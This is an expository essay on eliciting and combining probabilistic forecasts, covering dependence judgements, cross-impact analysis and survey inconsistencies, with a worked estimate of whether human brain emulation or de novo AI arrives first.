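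Skill at forecasting dates may not carry over to judging dependence either. In a rainfall study that Werner and colleagues describe, the experts who were best at estimating single quantities were not the best at judging how those quantities were related. Someone choosing forecasters for this task could first test them on pairs with known answers, such as yearly improvements in chips and in DNA sequencing.

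On this evidence, it is reasonable to ask several people for a correlation, convert each answer into the chance that one route arrives by its median date given that the other arrives by its own, and then ask each person whether they still agree with their answer. Clemen and Reilly recommend a similar combination of methods.

### Cross-impact analysis

Long before these experiments, forecasters tried to build scenarios from conditional probabilities. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 and first used it in *Future*, a game Kaiser Aluminum gave away for its centenary. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and the back of the card listed how the event changed the probabilities of others. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward programmed a computer to play the game many times and count how often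 each event occurred.

*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes how the method developed. Experts first estimate the probability that each event will happen by some year. For every pair, they then estimate what the probability of one event would become if the other happened. A computer picks an event at random, determines at random whether it happens, and adjusts the odds of the remaining events. For example, if one event would raise another's probability from 25% to 60%, the computer multiplies the second event's odds by 4.5 when the first happens. The run ends when every event has been decided, and the computer starts again.

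An expert's answers can easily contradict one another. If two events have probabilities of 50% and 60%, they must happen together at least 10% of the time, so the chance of the first given the second must be between 17% and 83%. In the example pair, A has a 73% chance of arriving by 2040 and B has a 20% chance, so B's chance of arriving by 2040, given that A has, can be at most about 27%. Anyone who puts it at 50% has either contradicted their own forecasts for A and B or started thinking about how A's success would affect B.

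Conditional estimates can stay within these limits and still contradict each other. In Gordon's own example, the use of plastics has a 15% chance of rising sixfold, and greater government intervention in innovation has a 20% chance. The rise in plastics would increase the chance of intervention to 30%, while intervention would reduce the chance of the rise to 10%. Both figures are within the limits, but the first implies a 4.5% chance that both events happen (0.15 × 0.30), and the second implies a 2% chance (0.20 × 0.10).

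The two judgements make sense as causal claims, because more plastic may provoke regulation, which may then discourage plastic. But they cannot both be conditional probabilities, because if one event makes a second more likely, the second must also make the first more likely. A forecaster could make the same mistake by saying that A's success would speed up B and that B's success would make people give up on A. Those statements describe what happens after the first arrival, so they do not give a correlation between undisturbed arrival dates.

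Gordon also points out that experts may already have allowed for the other events when they gave their first probabilities. If B's 20% already includes help from A, adjusting it for A counts that help twice.

A run in which both routes arrive by 2050 also does not show which came first, because the computer goes through the events in random order, unrelated to the order in which they would happen. Splitting each route into events such as "A arrives by 2030" and "A arrives by 2035" would solve this, but the number of questions grows quickly. Ten events require 90 conditional probabilities and 40 require 1,560, and Gordon warns that people are likely to tire before finishing that many.

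### When the dates contradict a known order

Even when logic settles the order of two milestones, forecasters sometimes give dates that reverse it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a case from its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One group of 1,714 gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group of 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

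| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet its median is 69 years later. No assumption about dependence can reconcile the two curves with the logical order, because if one milestone never comes after the other, its probability of having arrived must be at least as high at every date. For instance, if the curve for occupations stood at 20% in 2047, when the curve for tasks reaches 50%, there would be at least a 30% probability that machines could do every task before they could do every occupation.

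The survey assigned people to the questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the wording also differed, and only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only about feasibility.

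The same gap appeared in earlier surveys. In the 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers gave full automation a 50% chance within 122 years, far later than their date for high-level machine intelligence. In 2022 the median dates were 2164 for full automation and 2060 for high-level machine intelligence.

Another difference in wording had a large effect in 2023. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the year by which a milestone would be that likely. The other half were given fixed years and estimated the milestone's probability by each one. For high-level machine intelligence, the median was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. This 17-year difference is larger than the 15-year gap between A and B in the example pair, so comparing a fixed-years forecast for one route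 with a fixed-probabilities forecast for the other could reverse their apparent order.

The newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI, a different milestone again, so it does not resolve the contradiction. But the Institute surveys its panel every month and could ask the same people to date both of the older milestones and forecast their order. Their answers would show whether individuals contradict themselves or the gap appears only between groups.

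### Averaging forecasts before finding the order

Even when every forecaster is consistent, combining their dates can produce an order that none of them believes. Suppose two experts are both certain that A comes first, but one expects A in 2030 and B in 2040, while the other expects A in 2050 and B in 2060.

Averaging the two experts' forecasts separately for each route gives A an even chance of arriving in 2030 or 2050, and B an even chance of 2040 or 2060. If the routes are then assumed to be independent, the four combinations of dates are equally likely. In one of them, which neither expert thinks is possible, A arrives in 2050 and B in 2040, so A's probability of coming first falls to 0.75.

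The error can also make A look too likely to come first. Suppose the first expert expects A in 2030 and B in 2050, while the second expects B in 2035 and A in 2045. They disagree completely about the order, so the average probability that A comes first is 0.5. Pooling the experts' dates for each route and assuming independence again gives 0.75, because A arrives first in three of the four combinations of dates.

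The same problem arises when experts allow for uncertainty. Suppose two experts each think the routes are independent, with standard deviations of 8 years for A and 12 for B. One puts the medians at 2025 and 2040, and the other at 2045 and 2060. Each gives A a 0.85 chance of coming first. Averaging their probability distributions for each route's date, then assuming independence, gives 0.76.

Here the experts' disagreement makes the two dates correlated. If the first expert is right, both routes are early, and if the second is right, both are late. The combined dates have a correlation of 0.5, even though each expert puts the correlation at zero. Averaging the experts' correlations would miss this, because the average is also zero. Winkler and Clemen's advice to average correlations over many people works when everyone agrees about the separate distributions, as the students with their charts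 of returns did, but not when people disagree about the dates.

Werner and colleagues discuss how a weighted average of experts' joint forecasts can make two quantities dependent even when every expert agrees that they are independent. They doubt that this is always a fault, and for arrival dates the dependence seems right, because a reader who does not know which expert to believe should learn something about B from seeing A arrive late.

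The remedy is to find each forecaster's probability that A comes first, either by asking or by calculating it from that person's own dates and correlation, and then average these probabilities. This gives the same answer as averaging their full joint forecasts. It requires individual answers about both routes from the same people, but published surveys often give only the combined curve for each milestone. Documentation is not much better elsewhere. Of the case studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed, 37% did not report how they had combined their experts' judgements.

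### Direct questions and derived answers

A direct question about the order, like the one Metaculus asks about brain emulation, needs no copula and no assumption about undisturbed dates. Forecasters can also use knowledge that two separate curves leave out, such as a belief that B cannot work without a component that A's developers will build. The question is also easy to understand, as long as it specifies how to treat ties and routes that never arrive.

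The main disadvantage is that a single number doesn't show the reasoning behind it. If a forecaster says 0.9, nobody can tell whether a new estimate of B's cost should change that number, or by how much. A derived answer shows which input matters. The experiments on dependence also don't show much about how well people judge order, because those experiments tested a different skill.

A direct answer can also conflict with the forecaster's own dates. The next table takes the example pair's dates as given and shows what various direct answers would imply.

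| Stated chance that A comes first | Correlation implied by a Gaussian copula | Chance that B is later than its median if A is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | −0.57 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | None | – |
| 0.50 | None under any copula | – |

Someone who answers 0.8 is more likely to have rounded, or to not fully believe their own dates, than to believe that a late A makes an early B much more likely. Small changes in the stated probability of order correspond to very large changes in the correlation, so asking for that probability is a poor way to find out what someone thinks about dependence.

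For most purposes, it is better to report the derived answer and use the direct answer to check it. The two should swap roles when a forecaster has thought hard about the order but gave dates only because someone asked for them.

### A coherence check

One person should answer all the questions, ideally giving the direct answer first, so that the calculation does not influence it.

1. Define success on each route, and say how to count ties and routes that never arrive.
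2. Ask for the chance that A comes first, the chance that B does and the chance that neither arrives. With ties counted separately or ruled out, the answers should add up to one.
3. Ask for the dates by which each route is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have arrived, using the same wording for both. Make clear that these are undisturbed dates, and draw a curve through each set.
4. Find the largest gap between the curves in each direction, which gives the lowest and highest chance of A coming first that the dates allow. If the direct answer is outside these limits, the forecaster has to change either the dates or the answer.
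5. Ask for the chance that B is later than its median if A is later than its own, and convert it into a correlation.
6. Calculate the chance that A comes first from the curves and the correlation, and compare it with the direct answer.
7. If the two differ by more than a few percentage points, show the forecaster both and ask for reasons. Record the original answers as well as any revised ones.
8. Repeat with other forecasters, and average their final probabilities of order.

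Suppose a forecaster gives the dates of the example pair, a direct answer of 0.70 that A comes first, and a conditional chance of 0.6. The direct answer passes step 4 because the dates allow any probability from 0.56 to almost 1. But in step 6, the conditional chance gives a correlation of 0.31 and a 0.89 chance that A comes first. To keep both 0.70 and 0.6 under a Gaussian copula with the same spreads, the forecaster would have to move B's median from 2050 to about 2041.

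They might accept the earlier date because they had forgotten some recent progress on B. They might raise 0.70 closer to 0.89. Or they might explain that B will probably succeed just before A in many scenarios, a pattern that the dates permit but a Gaussian copula cannot represent. Gordon leaves these choices to the people who made the judgements, and considers what they learn from choosing one of the main benefits of the exercise.

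## Brain emulation against de novo AI: a worked forecast

Real forecasts for the two routes are harder to compare than the example pair. They describe different events, some don't give a full range, and the uncertainty about emulation extends past 2200. A forecaster who puts them in the same terms can still estimate a rough probability of which route arrives first.

### Current forecasts

The table gives recent forecasts from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The panel's dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely.

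| Event | Forecast made | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full emulation of a human brain (Metaculus) | October 2025 | January 2042 | November 2073 | 2207 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | October 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | May 2026 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |

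The range in brackets after each Metaculus median covers the middle half of the forecast. Metaculus doesn't explain this where it prints the range, but its *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) lists the quartiles beside the same figures. The 173 people who forecast the emulation date therefore give emulation a one-in-four chance of arriving by January 2042 and a one-in-four chance of arriving after 2207 or never.

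The AI forecasts change quickly. In February 2025 the median for general AI was April 2030. By late October 2025 it was June 2033, with an upper quartile of June 2045, according to the Metaculus page for a related question (Anthony, 2020). A year later the median was back in 2030 and the upper quartile had moved almost nine years earlier. The upper quartile matters more than the median here because emulation is very unlikely to come first unless AI arrives late.

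Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on geopolitical questions, gave the Institute's panel a median of 2047, also with an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. The other recent estimate for emulation is Schons's optimistic date of the late 2040s, which could slip by 20 to 50 years.

### Aligning the events

The two AI milestones differ a lot. Metaculus requires a general AI to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, among other things. Human judges exchange text, images and audio files with the AI and try to identify it as a machine, according to the copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The 20-year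 gap between the medians reflects both this higher standard and disagreement about progress, so it makes sense to run the calculation once with each forecast.

A bigger problem is that the Metaculus emulation forecast presumably counts emulations that AGI helps to build. A smooth curve through its median and lower quartile also gives a 7% chance of a human emulation by the start of 2031, even though Schons, who is optimistic about the field, thinks a well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish will take three to eight years.

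His estimate is a better basis for an undisturbed date because he doubts that AI will speed up the work much. He didn't attach probabilities to his dates, but one reasonable reading gives emulation a 10% chance by 2047, his date under optimistic assumptions, and a 50% chance by 2077. He expects the first emulation to be generic, built from data on many brains, so these dates don't apply to copying a particular person.

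A normal curve for the date itself would fit these lopsided forecasts badly. A normal curve for the logarithm of the wait, counted from the start of 2027, fits much better and puts no probability in the past. Each forecast then needs two numbers, a median wait *m* and a standard deviation *s* of its logarithm:

- Early AI (Metaculus, general AI): *m* = 3.9 years, *s* = 1.37.
- Late AI (Forecasting Research Institute): *m* = 29.6 years, *s* = 1.07.
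- Emulation (from Schons): *m* = 50 years, *s* = 0.715.

The late AI curve includes the panel's 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, which moves its median from 2050 to 2056. It matches the panel's overall chances to within a year: 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100.

| Chance of arrival before the start of | 2031 | 2037 | 2047 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 51% | 75% | 88% | 94% | 98% |
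| Late AI | 3% | 16% | 36% | 54% | 80% |
| Emulation, from Schons | 0% | 1% | 10% | 28% | 70% |
| Emulation, from Metaculus | 7% | 18% | 31% | 42% | 60% |

### Limits, independence and correlation

With early AI dates, the gap between the AI curve and Schons's emulation curve is largest in mid-2043, when AI is 85% likely to have arrived and emulation 6%. AI therefore has at least a 79% chance (85% minus 6%) of arriving first, however the two dates depend on each other.

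With late AI dates, the limits are nearly useless, because emulation's chance of coming first could be anywhere from 1% to 73%. The upper limit is 73% because the AI curve is at most 27 percentage points above the emulation curve, in early 2053. The lower limit is 1% because the emulation curve is slightly above the AI curve after about 2170.

Assuming a Gaussian copula with correlation ρ, the shortcut for normal dates works on the logarithms too:

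P(emulation first) = Φ(−ln(m_E / m_A) / √(s_A² + s_E² − 2ρ s_A s_E)).

For early AI and no correlation, ln(50/3.9) is 2.55 and the square root is 1.54, so the probability that emulation comes first is Φ(−1.65), or about 5%. The next table covers correlations from 0.1 to 0.5, the range that the shared drivers suggest.

| Emulation comes first | Early AI | Late AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits without any assumption about dependence | 0–21% | 1–73% |
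| Independent | 4.9% | 34% |
| Correlation 0.1 | 4.2% | 33% |
| Correlation 0.3 | 2.8% | 32% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 1.6% | 29% |

When AI is forecast to arrive early, raising the correlation from zero to 0.5 cuts emulation's chance of arriving first by two-thirds. Switching between the two AI forecasts has a larger effect, changing that chance by a factor of about eleven at a correlation of 0.3. Someone with limited time should therefore spend it on estimating the AI dates rather than the correlation.

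There is some reason to favour the early ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. This counts against the panel's dates, but it is weaker evidence about the late tail, because a forecaster could have been wrong about every recent result and still be right that some last obstacle will take decades.

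Suppose a forecaster thinks the early curve is three times as likely to be right as the late one. Emulation's chance of arriving first is then 0.75 × 2.8% + 0.25 × 32%, or about 10%, and about four-fifths of that comes from the late curve. If the forecaster favors the early curve by nine to one, the chance is still nearly 6%, about twice what the early curve alone gives.

Using Metaculus's own emulation curve and assuming independence gives a 13% chance that emulation arrives first with early AI, and 41% with late AI. These figures are too high because the curve includes emulations that arrive early only with AGI's help. Freund's model illustrated the same error.

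### The direct Metaculus question

The Metaculus question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) stood at 1% in October 2025, with 434 forecasters. A similar question, on whether mind uploading will happen before AGI, stood at 0.5% in October 2026, with 92 forecasters.

The rules explain some of the difference from the derived figures. The 2016 question resolves as ambiguous if neither route has succeeded by 2060, which excludes the worlds where emulation is most likely to come first. With a correlation of 0.3, applying this rule reduces emulation's chance of coming first from 2.8% to 1.4% with early AI, and from 32% to 21% with late AI.

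The 1% is a year older than the AI dates behind the early AI figure, so their apparent close match may be misleading. With the Metaculus dates of October 2025, the same rule gives 3.8%. Lowering that to 1% would take a correlation of about 0.6, a little above the range the shared drivers suggest.

It is plausible, though, that the two arrival dates are more strongly linked in the extremes, which a Gaussian copula with a modest correlation largely misses. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters put a 1.7% probability on general AI arriving after 2199. A world without general AI in 2200 has probably been through a catastrophe or a permanent ban on advanced computing, and would have no emulations either. If emulation instead succeeded in most of those worlds, they alone would give emulation more than a 0.5% chance of coming first.

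Help from AI explains most of the apparent conflict between the direct answer and Metaculus's own emulation date. Emulation can have a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2042 and only a 1% chance of arriving before AGI if AGI comes first in nearly all the cases where emulation arrives by then. But another Metaculus forecast puts the chance that uploading will have happened by five years after AGI at only 4.5%. In most cases where emulation arrives before 2042, it would therefore have to come more than five years after AGI, which is possible only if AGI arrives by about 2036. Forecasters give AGI a 75% chance of arriving by then, so the forecasts are consistent, but only barely.

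The result also depends on the early tail of the emulation forecast. Lowering the chance of emulation by 2047 from 10% to 5%, with the same median, reduces the derived probability from 3.8% to 2.4%. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between 5% and 10%.

The Metaculus question's definitions also lower the direct answer. An emulated human must be "functioning, lasting, sane", so an emulation that couldn't form new memories would probably fail. The AI only has to equal or surpass "most or all core human cognitive capabilities", and a generous judge might soon decide that one has.

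Someone who answers the ordering question now may not be scored until 2060, so they have little reason to work out whether 1% or 3% is right. The incentive is even weaker for the emulation date, which Metaculus may not settle until 2300. The three questions also drew different crowds, with 173 people forecasting the emulation date, 434 the order and about 1,900 the date of general AI, so the forecasts could be inconsistent even if each person's were consistent.

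For AI of the kind Metaculus describes, a 1% to 3% chance of emulation arriving first seems reasonable. The direct answer reflects knowledge that the curves omit, such as how far the field is from emulating even a worm, but its precision at such low probabilities is doubtful. It provides little information about the Forecasting Research Institute's more demanding milestone. A forecaster who accepts the panel's dates would need a very strong reason to put emulation's chance as low as 1%.

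### What would change the order

The next table shows the effect of three changes, with a correlation of 0.3 and no deadline.

| Change | Emulation first, early AI | Emulation first, late AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 32% |
| A 20-year halt to AI alone, from 2027 | 19% | 54% |
| Funding that halves every wait for emulation | 8% | 56% |
| A cost limit that makes the wait for emulation 20% longer | 2% | 26% |

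In the halt scenario, governments stop AI development at the start of 2027, it resumes in 2047 exactly where it left off, and emulation research continues at its usual pace. With early AI dates, emulation has only about a one-in-five chance of coming first, because it has a 10% chance of arriving during the halt and the median arrival of AI is less than four years after the halt ends. Emulation would be more likely than AI to come first only if the halt lasted much longer or set AI development back a long way.

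AI-scale funding might not halve the wait. Schons's date already assumes tens of billions of dollars, and the validation of a species can't finish before the experiments on it begin, however much is spent. The funding row is therefore closer to an upper limit than a central estimate.

Definitions can change the answer as much as a halt can. If we use the 2023 survey's dates for automating every occupation, which have a median of 2116, emulation has a 64% chance of coming first. But the survey's dates for tasks contradict its dates for occupations, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* recommends combining the answers to both questions.

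The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI can cost at most five times as much as a human worker. The emulation forecasts set no cost limit, but a fair comparison should apply the same one. In Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019), the median forecast for running the first emulation is about $7,200 per hour of experience, far more than five times the hourly pay of most professionals. The quartiles are $110 and $368,000, so the first emulation might meet the limit but probably wouldn't. The last row of the table assumes that an affordable emulation takes 20% longer.

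### Bets on which route dominates

The economist Robin Hanson has bet on emulation more than once, including a bet with Matthew Barnett that emulations, or "ems", will come before de novo AGI. As of October 2024, the 71 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning.

Hanson's earlier bet with Joshua Fox shows how an economic definition can change who wins. The bet is settled when machines of human level or better first control more computing power than ordinary humans do. Hanson wins if emulation-based machines then control more of that power than other AI does. The bet was at even odds, and the loser pays whatever $3,000 invested in a broad share fund has become by then. Doubtful cases are judged by whether the machines are closer to a copy of one brain's connections or to the general algorithms in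 AI journals, so a hybrid could count for either side.

Under these terms, arriving first is neither necessary nor enough to win the bet. An expensive emulation could arrive before AI and never control much computing power. Or AI could arrive first and help create cheap emulations, which might take over most computers before the date that decides the bet. The speed-up after AGI could therefore decide the bet, even though it has no effect on which route arrives first. Metaculus's 4.5% chance of uploading within five years of AGI suggests that the speed-up would help Hanson only a little, unless machines took decades to gain control of most computing power.

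Hanson expects copying the human mind to be cheaper than designing a replacement from scratch, as with cities, languages and legal codes, because the mind contains a huge amount of detailed adaptation and the economy has adapted to it in turn. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* reports that in 2024 he still expected brain emulations before other cheap AGI. His argument was stronger when AI meant hand-written algorithms, because language models acquire much of that detail from human writing, without anyone copying a brain or writing the detail in by hand.

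### If years pass and neither route arrives

Suppose it is the start of 2037 and neither route has arrived. Under the early AI forecast, the chance of no AI by then was only about 24%, so the forecaster has learned a lot about AI. The chance of no emulation by then was 99% under the emulation forecast, so its absence adds very little information. The table shows how emulation's chance of coming first would change.

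| Neither has arrived by the start of | Early AI, independent | Early AI, correlation 0.3 | Late AI, independent | Late AI, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 3% | 34% | 32% |
| 2037 | 19% | 11% | 40% | 37% |
| 2047 | 30% | 20% | 46% | 43% |

Under the early AI forecast, if ten years pass without AI, its median arrival date moves from 2030 to about 2046. If the routes are independent, emulation's median stays at about 2077 and its chance of coming first rises to 19%. If the routes have a correlation of 0.3, whatever delayed AI has probably delayed emulation too, so emulation's median moves to the early 2090s and its chance of coming first rises only to 11%.

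The delay would also be evidence about which AI forecast was right. By 2037, the forecaster who gave the early curve three-to-one odds would think the late one slightly more likely. With a correlation of 0.3 throughout, emulation's overall chance of arriving first would rise from 10% to 25%, and to 35% if neither had arrived by 2047. The increase is larger than in either of the table's columns for that correlation because part of it comes from giving the late curve more weight.

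One check on these numbers is the chance that emulation has arrived by 2053 if AI has not. The curves put this at 18% if the two arrival dates are independent. At a correlation of 0.3, it is 12% with late AI dates and 6% with early ones. The thinly traded Manifold market on the same condition stood at 38%, and Eth's estimate in its comments was 2.5%. The calculated chances fall between these two forecasts, and the wide spread shows how little forecasters agree about a world in which AI is slow.

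Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, argues that this possibility is a reason to fund emulation now. He starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects the current growth in AI computing to be a one-off. Companies are quickly raising their spending, specialising their chips and finding the easiest improvements to algorithms. Aschenbrenner thinks further growth will be much slower once the largest clusters cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Koene adds that if AGI has not arrived by then, more scaling is unlikely to be a cost-effective way to reach it. Developers will need new ideas, which may have to come from the brain, and whole-brain research takes years to produce them.

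A hedge can be worthwhile even if it will probably not be needed. But Koene wants emulation research largely for its insights into how different parts of the brain work together. If AI developers used those insights, they might build brain-inspired AI before emulation arrives. His hedge therefore suits someone who wants advanced AI by any route better than someone who wants emulation to come first.

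Scaling has also not stalled so far. Todd wrote in March 2025 that four sources of progress, including larger training runs and more computing power used while a model answers, would keep working through 2028. In October 2026 he found that all four were still working.

If scaling stalls, the reason will matter more than the date. The limits Aschenbrenner describes would mostly slow AI, because a shortage of brain data holds emulation back more than a shortage of chips. A forecaster who saw AI stall because of those limits should use figures close to those that assume independence. If AI stalled because a war had closed chip factories and emptied research budgets, emulation would be delayed by years too, and even the 11% for 2037 could be too high.
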